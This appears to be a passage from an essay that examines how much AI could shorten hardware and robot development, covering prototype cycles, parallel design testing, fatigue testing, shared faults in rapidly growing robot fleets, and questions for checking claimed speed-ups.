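| Speed of the work | Three cycles (months) | Two cycles (months) | One cycle (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Design ten times faster | 38.4 | 25.6 | 12.8 |
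| All three changes | 17.4 | 11.6 | 5.8 |

Only the last figure is more than ten times better than the original. To reach it, the company has to do all the work faster, get the product right in one cycle, and eliminate every test of fixed length.

The clearest savings in calendar time have come from removing cycles. When Toyota went from five cycles to two, it became about 1.7 times as fast from detailed design to production, though simulation was only one of the reasons. Japanese projects became only about 1.1 times as fast during the 1990s when measured from the first work on the concept.

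Companies have achieved much larger speedups within a cycle, but only for small parts of the work. Recalculating the airflow over a changed wing is more than a hundred times faster than building a new wind-tunnel model, but designing the cruise shape is only a small part of an airliner's aerodynamic development.

Fatigue tests have hardly benefited from simulation, and development schedules still include them, along with certification flights, sled tests of ejection seats and the soaking of composite coupons.

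AI might remove more cycles than earlier software did, because it could learn more from each one. In the comments on the note, one of Forethought's researchers guessed that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each experiment and each robot produced, but expected this to be a one-time gain. A robot population that would have reached a certain doubling time at 100 billion robots would reach it at 10 billion, and costs would then fall at the usual rate per doubling.

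Another commenter thought the advantage might keep growing, arguing that modern engineers can build a rope bridge that carries the required weight on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand attempts. But modern engineers can do this partly because earlier engineers measured the strength of rope. With an untested fibre, they would first have to break samples to measure its strength.

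How far AI could shorten development also depends on how many rounds of prototypes a product normally needs. If a new kind of artificial muscle would normally take ten rounds, learning ten times as much from each might reduce them to one or two. A carmaker that already needs only two rounds can remove at most one without giving up physical prototypes altogether.

### Why robots could be easier than cars and aircraft

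Factory robots and machines carry no passengers, so their makers don't have to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours. A fenced-off machine also needs far less approval than an airliner. A company can afford to break complete robot arms in tests instead of starting with material samples and working up to larger parts, as aircraft makers do.

It can also build many designs at once, as SpaceX does with a much more expensive product. Suppose each new design for a joint has a 20 per cent chance of working. Trying one design at a time would take five rounds on average. With 20 designs in the first round, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^20, or almost 99 per cent.

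The calculation assumes that the designs fail independently. If all 20 use a grease that thickens in the cold, they may all fail together. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the broader point that research can absorb only as much effort as people or AIs can divide up, coordinate and recombine. A million AI engineers could propose a million joints, but they would need a way to choose which to build and to combine what they learned.

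Makers of factory machines can also save tests by overdesigning parts, because extra weight matters little in a machine bolted to the floor. In the earlier A-basis strength example, they could test five coupons instead of 30 and make the part 19 per cent thicker.

Extra thickness helps even more with fatigue. If a part is pulled along its length, making it 25 per cent thicker cuts the stress by a fifth and, with a fatigue exponent of 5, makes it last about three times as long. The stress can then be 25 per cent higher than the designer predicted, and the part will still last as long as intended. A moving arm benefits less, because a heavier arm needs stronger motors and puts more load on its bearings.

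Design also takes up a larger share of development time for many factory machines than for an airliner. *Toward deep automation* argues that chains of simple devices, each making one motion, are much cheaper for mass production than humanoid robots, so future factories won't be full of humanoids. If such a device costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, a chain of 1,000 of them produces 1,000 times as much per dollar as the robots do. The obstacle is designing all those devices for one product, which AI could do.

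For a machine like that, a tenfold design speed-up accelerates development much more. If the machine takes ten months to design, one to build and one to test, designing it ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to three. That makes development four times as fast, compared with 1.6 times for the 60-month programme. Robot makers therefore have good reason to expect larger gains than carmakers got, especially when they combine familiar motors, steel and bearings in new ways.

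### Why the gains might not carry over

These advantages are smallest where a robot needs something new. Engineers can use decades of measurements to simulate a steel arm, but not a soft artificial muscle. If the new material weakens after a million contractions, someone has to contract it about a million times to find out. At one contraction per second, that takes 11.6 days, and ten million contractions take almost four months. A company can still improve robots by choosing better combinations of known parts, but the large cost reductions that Forethought's acceleration needs might eventually depend on new materials and processes.

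AI may also lack the right records. *Who's working on it* argues that an AI would need detailed logs of how real projects fail and how people adjust and repair them, not just the tidy results that experimenters report after solving the problems. Toyota's postmortems contain this kind of information, but companies rarely publish such records.

Some of the machines in an industrial explosion are also expensive to break. Robots need chips, electricity and chemicals, and a chip factory or a nuclear power station is more like an airliner than a robot arm, because it costs billions and its owner can't build 20 versions and keep the best. Forethought notes that if one type of capital improves more slowly than robots and has no substitute, it could hold back everything else. Copying existing power stations, as Binder's calculation assumes, would avoid the design risk but would not make them cheaper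 or quicker to build.

Rapid growth also multiplies the effects of a shared fault. If robots double in number every d days and a fault takes L days to appear, then by the time the oldest robots fail, the fleet has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The earlier example of a bearing that wears out after 8,000 hours, or 400 days at 20 hours a day, gives these results:

| Doubling time | Growth of the fleet before the first failures | Share of robots built in that time |
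|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1 times | 53% |
| 3 months | 21 times | 95% |

All the newer robots have the same bearing. An airline can ground its aircraft and borrow others, but if these robots also make the replacement bearings, a fault in the bearing could slow production of the replacements.

Still, the faster fleet isn't necessarily worse off. When the first robots fail, 95 per cent of the fleet is younger, and most of those robots have months of life left. The company could change their bearings in time if it understood the failure quickly. It could also run a few early robots 24 hours a day. They would reach 8,000 hours after 333 days, so the company would have 67 days' warning. Using two kinds of bearing from different factories would also limit the damage.

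A fault with an external trigger is more dangerous because it can affect old and new robots on the same day. Examples would be a battery that fails in severe cold or a control program that misreads a certain date. A fleet of a billion identical robots would need more protection against such faults than a factory with a hundred, even though each robot is equally cheap. The fleet's owner might have to do some of the slow testing that a small manufacturer can reasonably skip.

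### Checking a claimed speed-up

Someone who hears that AI makes hardware development five or ten times faster can ask these questions:

1. Which dates does the claim compare? A programme that starts with an approved design looks much shorter than one that starts with the first idea.
2. Was the earlier product equally new, and did it have to meet the same requirements? Sharing a platform or dropping a test saves time without any help from AI.
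3. Which work became faster, and how much of the critical path did it take up? The formula for D, B and T gives the effect on the whole programme.
4. Did the company need fewer prototype cycles, or did it finish each one sooner? If it skipped a cycle, its models had to be right about whatever that cycle would have tested.
5. Which tests remain, and what determines their length? Robots can shorten the wait for a technician, but not the wait for a bearing to wear out.
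6. Have engineers validated the models on similar materials, joints and loads? Blind predictions are the best evidence.
7. Is the figure a measurement, a plan or a salesperson's estimate? A measured time to first flight is also no evidence about the time to regular service.
8. How many units will exist before a slow fault could appear, and who will pay to repair them?
9. Does the product depend on something else that improves more slowly?

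*Toward deep automation* quotes a BBC report about a Chinese company that found the arm of its chess-playing robot would push the price up to around $40,000. The company says it then used AI to help with the engineering and brought the cost down to $1,000. The 40-fold difference is between an expected price and a cost. Both figures come from the company, and neither measures development time. The example is evidence that AI can help make a robot cheaper, but not that it makes hardware development 40 times faster.

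The question about other products matters most for claims about hardware progress in general. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to develop a new robot arm from 12 months to three, and the time needed to develop the chip that controls it from 36 months to 24. If each new arm can use an existing chip, arms improve four times as fast as before. If every worthwhile improvement needs a new chip, each generation of arms takes 24 months instead of 36, so arms improve only 1.5 times as fast. The average of the two speed-ups, 2.75, is wrong in both cases.
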